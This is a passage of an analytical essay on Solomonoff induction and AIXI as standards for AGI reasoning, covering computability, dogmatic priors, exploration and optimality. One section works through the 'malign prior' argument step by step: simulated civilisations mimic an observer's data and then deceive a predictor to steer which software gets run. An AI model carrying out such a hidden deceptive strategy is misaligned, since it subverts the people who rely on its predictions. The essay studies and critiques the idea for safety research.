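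In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg adds that even the link between probability and short descriptions is optional. The usual definition feeds the machine tosses of a fair coin, which makes shorter inputs more likely. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times out of ten, an input of ten ones, with a probability of about 0.35, is much more likely than an input of two zeros, with a probability of 0.01. Yet the biased coin produces the same class of predictors as the fair one, with the same guarantee. These predictors are reliable because of dominance, which does not depend on describing them in terms of simplicity.

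A weak version of Occam's razor still holds on any machine. Since the weights cannot add up to more than 1, at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1000 or more. There are infinitely many complicated hypotheses, so nearly all of them must get tiny weights. But scientists usually want the razor for choosing between two particular hypotheses, and this weak version cannot be used for that. Preferring the simpler one because simple theories have worked well in the past is itself induction.

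### A predictor outside its own class

The convergence theorem assumes that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that statisticians face computability restrictions that nature, as far as he knew, does not. A defender of the prior can respond with a weaker claim, like the one the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made for induction. He accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. Dominance seems to provide such a guarantee, because the limit on the mixture's losses holds for any data, including data that no program could generate. If people and machines can only use computable methods, then a predictor that keeps up with all of those methods does about as well as anyone could ask.

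The universal predictor isn't computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the key argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. Before each bit, we calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1. If this is above 1/2, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. A program can follow these steps, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. A mixture of all computable predictors does learn them all, so it cannot be computable.

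Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, in a way that seems to avoid this problem. His framework admits semimeasures and requires only that a program can approach their values from below. This larger class contains a mixture of all its members. But a prediction is a ratio, $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, and even if programs can approach two numbers from below, there may be no program that approaches their ratio from below. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the universal predictions fall outside the class. Sterkenburg shows that weakening the computability requirement further does not help, because a version of Putnam's argument applies at every level. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

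Using an approximation does not avoid the problem either. Anyone who wants an actual forecast has to stop calculating at some point, and if a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) connects this with the choice of machine. Different universal priors converge as data accumulate, which is the usual reason not to worry about that choice, but their computable approximations do not always converge. An approximation may therefore never lose the bias of the machine its designer chose, and the exact prior is unusable in practice. This leaves open whether an uncomputable ideal can still guide a computable agent.

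### Could simulated agents corrupt the predictions?

Another objection concerns what the short programs might contain. A program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it takes to run, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the inhabitants of such universes could manipulate anyone who relied on the universal prior. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, worked out the argument in more detail:

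1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and which cell to print. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics has a short program. They realise that anyone elsewhere who uses the universal prior gives weight to whatever this program prints.
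3. They work out which parts of their world a short program would be likely to print, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals, and take control of those parts.
4. They simulate other universes and look for someone who is about to base an important decision on the universal prior. They then reproduce that person's past observations in the cells they control, so their program matches the data and keeps its weight.
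5. At the decisive moment, they change the output to steer the decision. If the question is which software to run next, they could make software that serves their own goals look best.

The honest hypothesis, a program that simulates our universe, could be longer than the hostile one, because it also has to pick out the particular camera or keyboard that supplies the data, which could take many bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our physics takes 1,000 bits and finding the camera takes another 400, while the other universe takes 1,100 bits and finding the right cell takes 200. The hostile hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter and has $2^{100}$ times as much weight.

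Xu argues that the inhabitants can gain more by being selective. They can ignore every universe except those that use a reference machine on which their own universe has a short program, and he guesses that these might make up one in a million to one in a billion. They can also ignore all but the most important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. If these guesses are right, being selective in both ways would gain them about 30 to 40 bits, but nobody has calculated the real figures.

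Solomonoff's theorem offers little protection, because it limits the total error but not when errors occur. A hostile program can predict perfectly for a million bits and then mislead the predictor once. That adds at most 1 to the total squared error, far below the limit of 347 for a world with a 1,000-bit program.

An obvious objection is that a program that behaves well and then changes needs extra bits to specify the change. Xu answers that the program contains only the physics of a universe, whose inhabitants decide for themselves when to deceive, so it need not specify the change.

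Critics also doubt that the inhabitants could find out which part of their universe the program prints, because nothing they observe would reveal it. Christiano replies that they could try many likely places at once. They would only need to do better than a program that reads one particular camera on Earth, and nobody built that camera to be easy for a short program to find.

Different groups of inhabitants might also have opposing aims and cancel each other out. Xu thinks the simplest universe may outweigh the rest, or that only a few groups would care about any one decision.

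### Wyeth's change of mind and Kosoy's alternative

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument, complaining in January 2025 that nobody had proved any of it. He used the name Predictoria for the universe where the prior is used and Adversaria for the universe whose inhabitants try to influence the predictions. Adversaria affects the predictions only if it could have produced everything observed in Predictoria so far, so anyone using the prior in Predictoria has to take seriously the possibility that their universe is a simulation. To Wyeth, the simulation hypothesis looked like ordinary physics with an unnecessary addition. He also thought that nobody in Predictoria could foresee when the simulators would intervene or what they would want, and that each day without an intervention would make one less likely.

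Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that the simulators need not make the program longer. If Adversaria has the same laws of physics as Predictoria and an equally simple beginning, its civilisation and simulations develop without the program having to describe them. The only comparison left is between the bits needed to find the right simulation in Adversaria and those needed to find the right planet in Predictoria.

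By April, further conversations had changed Wyeth's mind. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he writes that Solomonoff's prior does not assume that the predictor runs on a computer. Before any data arrive, the prior does not favor a robot's sensors as their source over the inside of a star or a dust cloud. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to pick out a thinking machine. The inhabitants of Adversaria care only about influencing decision-makers, so their program needs few of these extra bits. People know that anyone who reasons about our universe is part of it, and Wyeth suspects that leaving this out of the prior creates a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

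Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Its inhabitants might also have to coordinate with rivals that they can barely reason about. Predictoria would have to be computable and able to work out what Adversaria wants. Wyeth no longer sees an obvious flaw in the logic, but he guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. That seems reasonable, because both sides rely on bit counts that nobody knows how to make.

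Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents and took part in those conversations, prefers to replace the universal prior with an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that print what one observer sees, so they must specify where in the universe that observer is. Kosoy's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, including which computations take place in it, and the agent looks for itself among those computations. This is meant to stop the agent from assuming it has a special place in the world, and so to remove the advantage Adversaria gets from knowing where to look.

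Changing the prior may not be enough, however. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that Christiano's reasoning does not depend on Solomonoff's theory and that a more general argument can replace his. If so, an agent with a different prior could face the same problem whenever it had reason to think it might be in a simulation.

### A guarantee without a unique starting point

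None of this affects the dominance inequality. Anyone who gives positive weight to every computable world gets the same kind of long-run guarantee, with a loss of at most $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w is the weight on the true world. This supports a norm of open-mindedness, under which an AGI should not rule out any computable world in advance.

The universal prior does not settle which worlds an AGI should consider most likely. Two AGIs with different reference machines would make the same predictions after watching the same computable process for long enough, but until then they could disagree about almost everything. Designers could follow Solomonoff's later view and choose a machine on which well-established physics has a short program. They would then have to defend that choice as they would any other assumption about the world.

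The guarantee also assumes that the agent will keep receiving data whatever it believes. When an agent's actions determine what it observes, a bad prior can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

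## Does planning with the universal prior lead to good action?

Part of the guarantee for prediction does carry over to an agent that chooses its own actions. Write $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$ after history $h$, scaled to run from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 (full reward forever). Hutter proved that if $\mu$ is the true world and AIXI follows its own policy $\pi$, then with probability 1

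$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle $t$. In the long run, AIXI knows how much reward its own behaviour will bring. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that this generally doesn't extend to the actions it passes up. AIXI can be wrong about those forever.

### A button that AIXI never presses

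A small change to the two-button example can cause this. In worlds 1 and 2, button A always gives a reward of 0.5, while button B gives 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. The change adds a trap world with a 1-bit program, where A also gives 0.5 but a single press of B ends all reward. The weights of the trap, world 1 and world 2 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, a ratio of 8:4:1.

An agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles that tries B first gets nothing in the trap, $0.5(m-1)$ in world 1 and $m$ in world 2. Its expected total is

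$$\frac{8 \times 0 + 4 \times 0.5(m-1) + 1 \times m}{13} = \frac{3m-2}{13}$$

Pressing A throughout is worth $0.5m$, which is more than trying B is worth for every $m$. Over $m = 100$ cycles, the agent expects about 22.9 from trying B and 50 from pressing only A.

Before the trap was added, trying B was worthwhile if the agent had more than 4 cycles to live. Now a longer lifetime doesn't help, because an agent that tries B loses 0.5 per cycle if it is in the trap and gains 0.5 per cycle if it is in world 2. The trap therefore rules out B at every horizon if it has at least as much weight as world 2. If the trap's program had 5 bits instead of 1, the agent would try B when it had more than 8 cycles to live.

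Waiting doesn't help either, because A gives a reward of 0.5 in all three worlds, so even a million presses of A leave the probabilities unchanged. If the true world is world 2, AIXI gets half the reward it could for its whole life. Its predictions are correct in every cycle, so nothing prompts it to reconsider. A predictor with the same three hypotheses would identify the true world in one cycle if it watched someone else press B.

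### Four standards of optimality

Whether AIXI acts well in this example depends on what "optimal" means. The theory of universal agents has four main standards:

| Standard | What the agent must achieve | Does AIXI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | The highest average value, with worlds weighted by the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one | Yes, but so does every policy |
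| Self-optimisation | A value that approaches the best possible in every world, whichever policy produced the history | Only for classes of worlds where some policy can |
| Asymptotic optimality | A value that approaches the best possible in every world, along the agent's own history | No |

Leaving B alone is Bayes-optimal even when the true world is world 2, because this standard takes the agent's prior as given.

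Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior, which seems to make it more objective. Among the three worlds above, it rules out always pressing B, because an agent that tries B and switches to A if it gets nothing does equally well in the trap and in world 2, and better in world 1. But Leike and Hutter proved that Pareto optimality rules out no policy when all computable worlds are considered. If a policy and a rival act differently after some history, there is a computable world that reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent does what the policy would do next, and nothing if it does anything else. The rival does worse in that world, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. For the policy of always pressing B, one such world gives 0 for the first press and then 1 forever if the agent presses B again. The world's program has to contain only one finite history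 and one action, so the world is computable even if the policy is not.

Self-optimisation has the opposite problem, because no policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable worlds. After many presses of A, the trap and world 2 look the same, but the best action is A in the trap and B in world 2, so no policy can come close to the best value in both. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a class of worlds, then so is an agent that plans like AIXI with a mixture of exactly those worlds, but the class of all computable worlds doesn't meet that condition.

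Bayesian planners do better in some narrower classes of worlds. Leike and Hutter mention worlds where the latest state contains all the relevant information and the agent can get from any state to any other. No mistake is permanent there, and a Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon grows without limit eventually acts optimally.

### The dogmatic prior

The trap's 1-bit program may look contrived, but Leike and Hutter proved that some reference machine produces the same effect for any behaviour that a program can specify. Take a computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Define a world $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and that gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form a new mixture:

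$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because every computable world keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so observations leave the probability of $\nu$ at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ leads to hell with that probability and brings at most full reward otherwise, so its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.0099 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In that case, AIXI sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to bring more than 1% of full reward.

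Changing $\xi$ to $\xi'$ hardly affects a predictor. Every world keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight, so by the dominance argument the predictor loses at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, over its lifetime. But an agent that acts can lose nearly all the reward it could have earned because of the same change, and it may never discover this.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random.

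Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each program on the prior's reference machine starts with $m$ bits that determine which of the agent's actions are flipped before the rest of the program sees them. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Every policy is then Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

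One could reject such machines as unnatural. That is easy for the indifference prior, since its machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. Leike and Hutter calculate that with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends largely on the length of $\pi$'s description, so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" adds few. Leike and Hutter consider requiring any acceptable machine to have short translators to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

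The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure also depends on the choice of reference machine. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get almost the lowest possible score when the measure uses an ordinary machine, and on some machines an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. If an AGI's designers adopt AIXI's way of choosing actions, they therefore can't treat the reference machine as a technical detail.

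### What it takes to be optimal everywhere

Asymptotic optimality is the only standard in the table that is neither trivial nor dependent on the machine. Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets a version of it. Laurent Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that it does not, because AIXI eventually stops exploring. The paper also extended the result to any fixed prior.

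Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a small example to show how an agent can explore at first and then stop permanently. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. It discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5875 and ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. Suppose it tries the action at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the other action. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if the action would have started giving rewards at step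 1,000.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of the standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world $\nu$, the gap between the best possible value and its own,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its life shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they become rare enough.

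They proved that no deterministic agent with a computable discount function can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose one were, in a world where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. To approach the best value, it must stop making long runs of "down" after some time $T$. Now consider a second world that is identical, except that after $T$ a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it sees the same percepts in both worlds and never gets more than 0.5 per step. Always choosing "down" would be worth at least 0.75, so in the second world the gap between the agent's value and the best value never falls below 0.25.

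Exploring at random times avoids this problem because the agent never permanently stops experimenting. Lattimore and Hutter designed an agent that, with probability $1/n$ at step $n$, starts a burst of random actions lasting about $\log n$ steps. Otherwise, it plans using the first world on a list of worlds that is consistent with its history. They proved that this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds under the usual form of discounting. They expected that adding similar exploration to AIXI would make it weakly asymptotically optimal too.

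*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) went further with Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. It remained an open question whether a more far-sighted agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal too.

These agents meet a standard that AIXI fails, but the standard has a serious flaw. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. In the three-world example, an agent that presses B in the trap has a gap of zero forever after. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved a guarantee of this kind in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) for agents that plan as if they were in the most favourable world that still fits the evidence. In the same example,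 such an agent would press B in its first cycle.

Cohen and colleagues showed that the danger doesn't depend on the agent's design. Suppose an agent tries some sequence of actions only ten times, although it has endless opportunities to try again. Some computable world matches its experience so far but grants full reward forever after the eleventh try. The agent can't distinguish this world from its own without trying again, and if it never does, it is not optimal there. The same reasoning applies if it stops after any other finite number of tries. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

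An agent that never stops experimenting will keep trying courses of action that could be fatal. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. They count this as incapacity because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem excludes worlds that offer nearly full reward forever, because an agent in one of those could safely stop experimenting. A slightly weaker result holds for weak asymptotic optimality.

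An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from high up to find out whether it could fly. One of the three authors wondered about this as a child. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

Eventually acting optimally in every computable world is therefore a poor norm for an AGI that faces real dangers. Given their result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, which means giving up the aim of being optimal in every computable world.

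### Is AIXI's caution a virtue?

Cole Wyeth defends AIXI along similar lines. He accepts, as Solomonoff eventually did, that the choice of machine encodes prior knowledge, so Leike and Hutter's result doesn't surprise him. He thinks it is sensible for AIXI to decline an experiment that looks too risky under its prior. He adds that people can correct its mistaken beliefs by giving it a suitable history of actions and percepts, instead of letting it explore on its own. He doubts that anyone can expect more from a general agent.

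The point about supplied experience holds in the button example. AIXI's programs take actions as free inputs, so it doesn't matter who chose them. If the history includes one press of B followed by a reward of 1, only world 2 is consistent with it, and AIXI presses B from then on. A single departure from $\pi$ that earns any reward likewise refutes the dogmatic world $\nu$.

However, a participant in the online discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* doubted that an agent could shed such a prior during a training phase. Some priors would survive training. A designer can build a dogmatic prior around a world where departures from $\pi$ are harmless for the first million cycles and lead to hell after that. A million cycles of training would not count against this world. It has a low weight on most machines because its program has to specify when hell begins, but it has a high weight on some.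 Supplied experience can therefore correct AIXI only if its prior was reasonable to begin with. Someone also has to obtain that experience, and in the trap world, whoever presses B to find out what it does ends all reward.

Wyeth's defence is convincing as far as instrumental norms go. An agent that has good reason to think B is probably fatal ought to avoid it, even if B is harmless. But the agent with a dogmatic prior has no such reason. It expects hell because of the programming language someone chose for measuring program length. Both agents act Bayes-optimally, so Bayes-optimality can't be all that makes an action rational.

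### A universal agent that doesn't plan

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), a universal agent that neither simulates possible worlds nor plans ahead. In reinforcement learning, "model-free" methods learn how good actions are without learning how the world works. According to Kim and Lee, all previously known optimal agents in this general setting, including AIXI, relied on a model of the environment.

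AIQI uses universal induction to predict, for each available action, how much discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then continues to follow its own policy. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

The main technical difficulty is that the agent learns how well an action turned out only $H$ steps later. Kim and Lee solve this by having several predictors take turns forecasting returns, with each predictor's forecasts spaced far enough apart that it sees the result of one before making the next.

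Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can come arbitrarily close to strong asymptotic optimality. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, it can be set up so that the gap between its value and the best possible value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ in every world of the class. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. They also proved that AIQI's value under the mixture $\xi$, the quantity AIXI maximises, eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

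Both results assume that AIQI's hypotheses include the true distribution of its future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which in turn depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

The results show that an agent can come close to the best possible long-run value in every world of a very broad class without an explicit model of the world. An AGI is therefore not irrational merely because it doesn't plan as AIXI does. AIQI still relies on a broad prior, however, which supports the norm of open-mindedness more than any particular method of choosing actions.

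The two agents also differ in ways that matter for safety. AIQI never stops taking occasional random actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000. With two buttons, half of those random actions are presses of B. In the trap world, AIQI would therefore end all reward after about 20,000 cycles on average, or sooner if it chose B deliberately, and it would count as optimal from then on.

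Wyeth's remedy isn't reliable for AIQI either, because AIQI is not self-optimising, even in some classes of worlds where other policies are. If AIQI learns from a history that someone else produced, it may value each action by the reward that person went on to get, rather than the reward it could get itself. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it learns how the world responds to actions and then plans for itself.

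Kim and Lee's guarantee also doesn't limit how long AIQI can take to start acting well, whereas AIXI maximises expected reward from its first cycle. This difference matters for an AGI that could do irreversible harm early on, but AIXI has almost no evidence at that stage, so its choices depend mostly on its prior.

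## Can an agent that cannot be computed set the standard for one that can?

No machine can finish AIXI's calculation, so an AGI will have to use a method that requires less computation. The advice to come as close to AIXI as possible is useful only if a machine can get closer to AIXI and getting closer makes it a better agent.

### How far out of reach is AIXI?

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a simple procedure always ends up with the right answer to this halting problem. It runs the program, answers "no" while the program keeps going, and switches to "yes" if it stops. The procedure changes its answer at most once. But a "no" never becomes certain, because the program could always stop at the next step.

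A problem is limit computable if some procedure reaches the right answer after finitely many revisions, even if nobody can tell which revision is the last. A number is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge on it. If those estimates never fall, the program approaches the number from below.

The universal prior's weight for a given sequence is a number of this kind. A computer can run all programs for longer and longer, adding $2^{-\ell(q)}$ whenever a program $q$ prints the sequence. The total only rises, but nobody knows how much the slower programs will still add. The universal predictions are harder to calculate because they are ratios of such totals, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that they are still limit computable.

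The arithmetical hierarchy extends this ranking upwards. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for every" they need. "Does this program stop?" needs one, because it is about whether there is a step at which the program stops. "Does it stop on every input?" needs two, because it is about whether for every input there is such a step. Limit computable questions are exactly those that a computer could settle with an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. They are the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Each level above requires a more powerful oracle.

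*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies the computability of both the exact agent and an almost optimal one, whose value is always within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Almost optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows its world, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
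| AIXI with endless discounted rewards, original definition | At most two levels above limit computable; not limit computable on some reference machines | At most one level above; not limit computable on some reference machines |
| AIXI with endless discounted rewards, revised definition | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

The paper's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but the proofs establish this only for the original definition with endless rewards, on specially chosen reference machines. They leave open whether the exact agent is limit computable in the other versions.

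### Why no program can be AIXI

The proof that no exact version is computable works on every reference machine. Suppose that a program could carry out AIXI's policy. Then another program could simulate it and use the result to run a hostile world, which gives no reward while the agent follows that policy and full reward forever once it departs from it. This world is computable, so it has some positive weight, say 1/1024. AIXI eventually learns what its own behaviour earns, so its estimate of its future reward falls towards zero. Departing from the policy, however, is worth at least 1/1024 of full reward by its own estimate. Sooner or later it should depart, which contradicts the assumption that it was following AIXI's policy all along. (The same reasoning keeps AIXI out of the class of computable worlds it considers.)

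A variant of the two-button example shows why even an almost optimal agent can be uncomputable. The agent sees a number $n$, which picks out a program. Button A gives a reward of 0.5. Button B runs program $n$ and gives a reward of 1 if the program stops. If it never stops, the agent receives no further percept. Leike and Hutter chose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary universal mixture a weight of 1/8. The better button is then worth at least 1/8 of full reward more than the other, so any agent that stays within 1/9 of the best value must press B exactly when program $n$ stops. Anyone who could compute the agent's choices could therefore solve the halting problem.

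Exact optimality is harder still because of ties. Good enough estimates will eventually show which of two actions is better if their values differ, but they can never confirm that the values are equal. In the original two-button example, a lifetime of 4 cycles makes both plans worth exactly 2.0. An agent with converging estimates might see 2.001 against 1.999, then 1.9999 against 2.0001, and keep changing its mind forever, even though either choice would be fine. An agent that accepts a small loss can avoid this by switching only when the other action leads by more than $\varepsilon$.

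The original definition creates a further difficulty for agents with no final cycle. It calculates the total reward up to cycle $m$ and then lets $m$ grow without limit:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{1:m}} (\gamma_1 r_1 + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m)\,\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the discount on the reward in cycle $k$. A future in which the environment stops producing percepts has probability zero at large $m$, so it drops out of the sum, along with any rewards the agent received before the end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action pays 1, after which the environment ends, while the other pays 0.01 and is followed by an eternity of zeros. The original definition recommends the action that pays 0.01. To apply it, an agent would also have to work out which programs go on producing percepts forever, which is a "for every step, there is" question.

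The revised definition counts each reward when it arrives:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{1:m}} \gamma_m r_m\,\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

Under one definition, the optimal action is the one that gives a reward of 1, and the almost optimal agent is limit-computable. The two definitions agree in worlds that never end.

### Does "ought implies can" rule AIXI out?

Many philosophers accept the principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If this principle applies to machines, no AGI has a duty to choose exactly as AIXI would. But a standard can be useful even if nobody has a duty to meet it. No archer can hit the exact centre of a target, a point with no width, but we can still rank shots by their distance from it.

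Leike and Hutter posit a weaker requirement, that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it would be useless for guiding research. In effect, this is "ought implies can in the limit". The almost optimal agent under the revised definition meets this requirement. The margin $\varepsilon$ can even shrink to zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent loses little by being only almost optimal.

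However, this is a very weak sense of "can". Designers can interrupt a limit computable agent's program at any time to get an action, but they have no indication of how good that action is. If the agent has to choose between the buttons after program $n$ has run for a billion steps, its current answer is A, but the program might stop one step later. Every real agent has to act at some finite time, and the guarantee only covers the answer it would settle on if it could keep computing forever.

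AIXI is also not the only ideal that meets the requirement. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents a limit computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. Limit computability can rule out some ideals, but it is not enough to decide between the rest.

### When is one agent closer to AIXI than another?

There are several ways to measure how far a computable agent falls short of AIXI, and they can give conflicting results.

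In the two-button example, suppose an agent saves effort by ignoring programs longer than 3 bits and otherwise calculates exactly as AIXI does. It misses world 2, whose program has 4 bits, and considers only world 1, where B is worthless, so it never tries B. A second agent has no prior and does no planning. It tosses a coin. On heads, it tries B once and then keeps to whichever button pays more, and on tails, it always presses A. Under the full weighting, their expected rewards are:

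| Lifetime $m$ | Ignores long programs | Tosses a coin | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.55 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

The agent that ignores long programs is much closer to AIXI in method, and it keeps the hypotheses that hold 80% of the probability. But in any lifetime longer than 4 cycles, its shortfall in expected reward is twice the coin-tosser's. Since the case for AIXI as a standard is based on expected reward, the shortfall seems a better measure than similarity in method, and the crude rule often does better on it.

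In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster addressed a similar problem in economics with their theory of the second best. They showed that if one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best option. The usual example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes. In a perfect market, there would be no monopoly, and polluters would pay for the harm they cause. But if the government cannot tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly will raise output and therefore pollution, which may leave people worse off.

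The same can happen to an agent that improves its approximation of AIXI one step at a time. If we add the earlier trap world, where a single press of B ends all reward, and give it a 5-bit program, the exact agent tries B only if its lifetime is longer than 8 cycles. With a lifetime of 5 cycles, trying B has an expected value of about 2.36, less than the 2.5 from always pressing A.

| Longest program considered | First button | Expected reward under the full weighting |
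|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | A | 2.5 |
| 4 bits | B | 2.36 |
| 5 bits | A | 2.5 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 4 bits brings the agent's beliefs closer to AIXI's but makes the agent's behaviour worse, because it now knows what B might gain and still doesn't know what B might destroy.

Such setbacks cannot go on indefinitely. If the ignored programs have a total probability of $\delta$ and each cycle's reward is between 0 and 1, ignoring them lowers the agent's score by at most $\delta m$ over $m$ cycles. With 100 cycles left, ignoring a probability of 0.001 lowers the score by at most 0.1. So an agent that keeps adding programs approaches AIXI's score. But nobody can calculate $\delta$ exactly in the full model, since that would require knowing which of the longer programs fit the history. The ignored probability can also change suddenly. If somebody presses B and receives a reward of 1, the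 agent limited to 3 bits has no hypothesis left.

The philosopher Julia Staffel defends approximating a narrower ideal, coherent probabilities. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that people who cannot be perfectly coherent still benefit from reducing their incoherence in the right way. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both probabilities to 0.55 reduces the error to 0.505 in either case. Lowering only the second to 0.5 removes as much of the excess over 1, but raises the error to 0.61 if it stays dry.

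Her defence works because theorists of coherence can say which direction is right. An AGI's designers would need a similar account for AIXI, and adding programs in order of length does not provide one.

### A search for provably good programs

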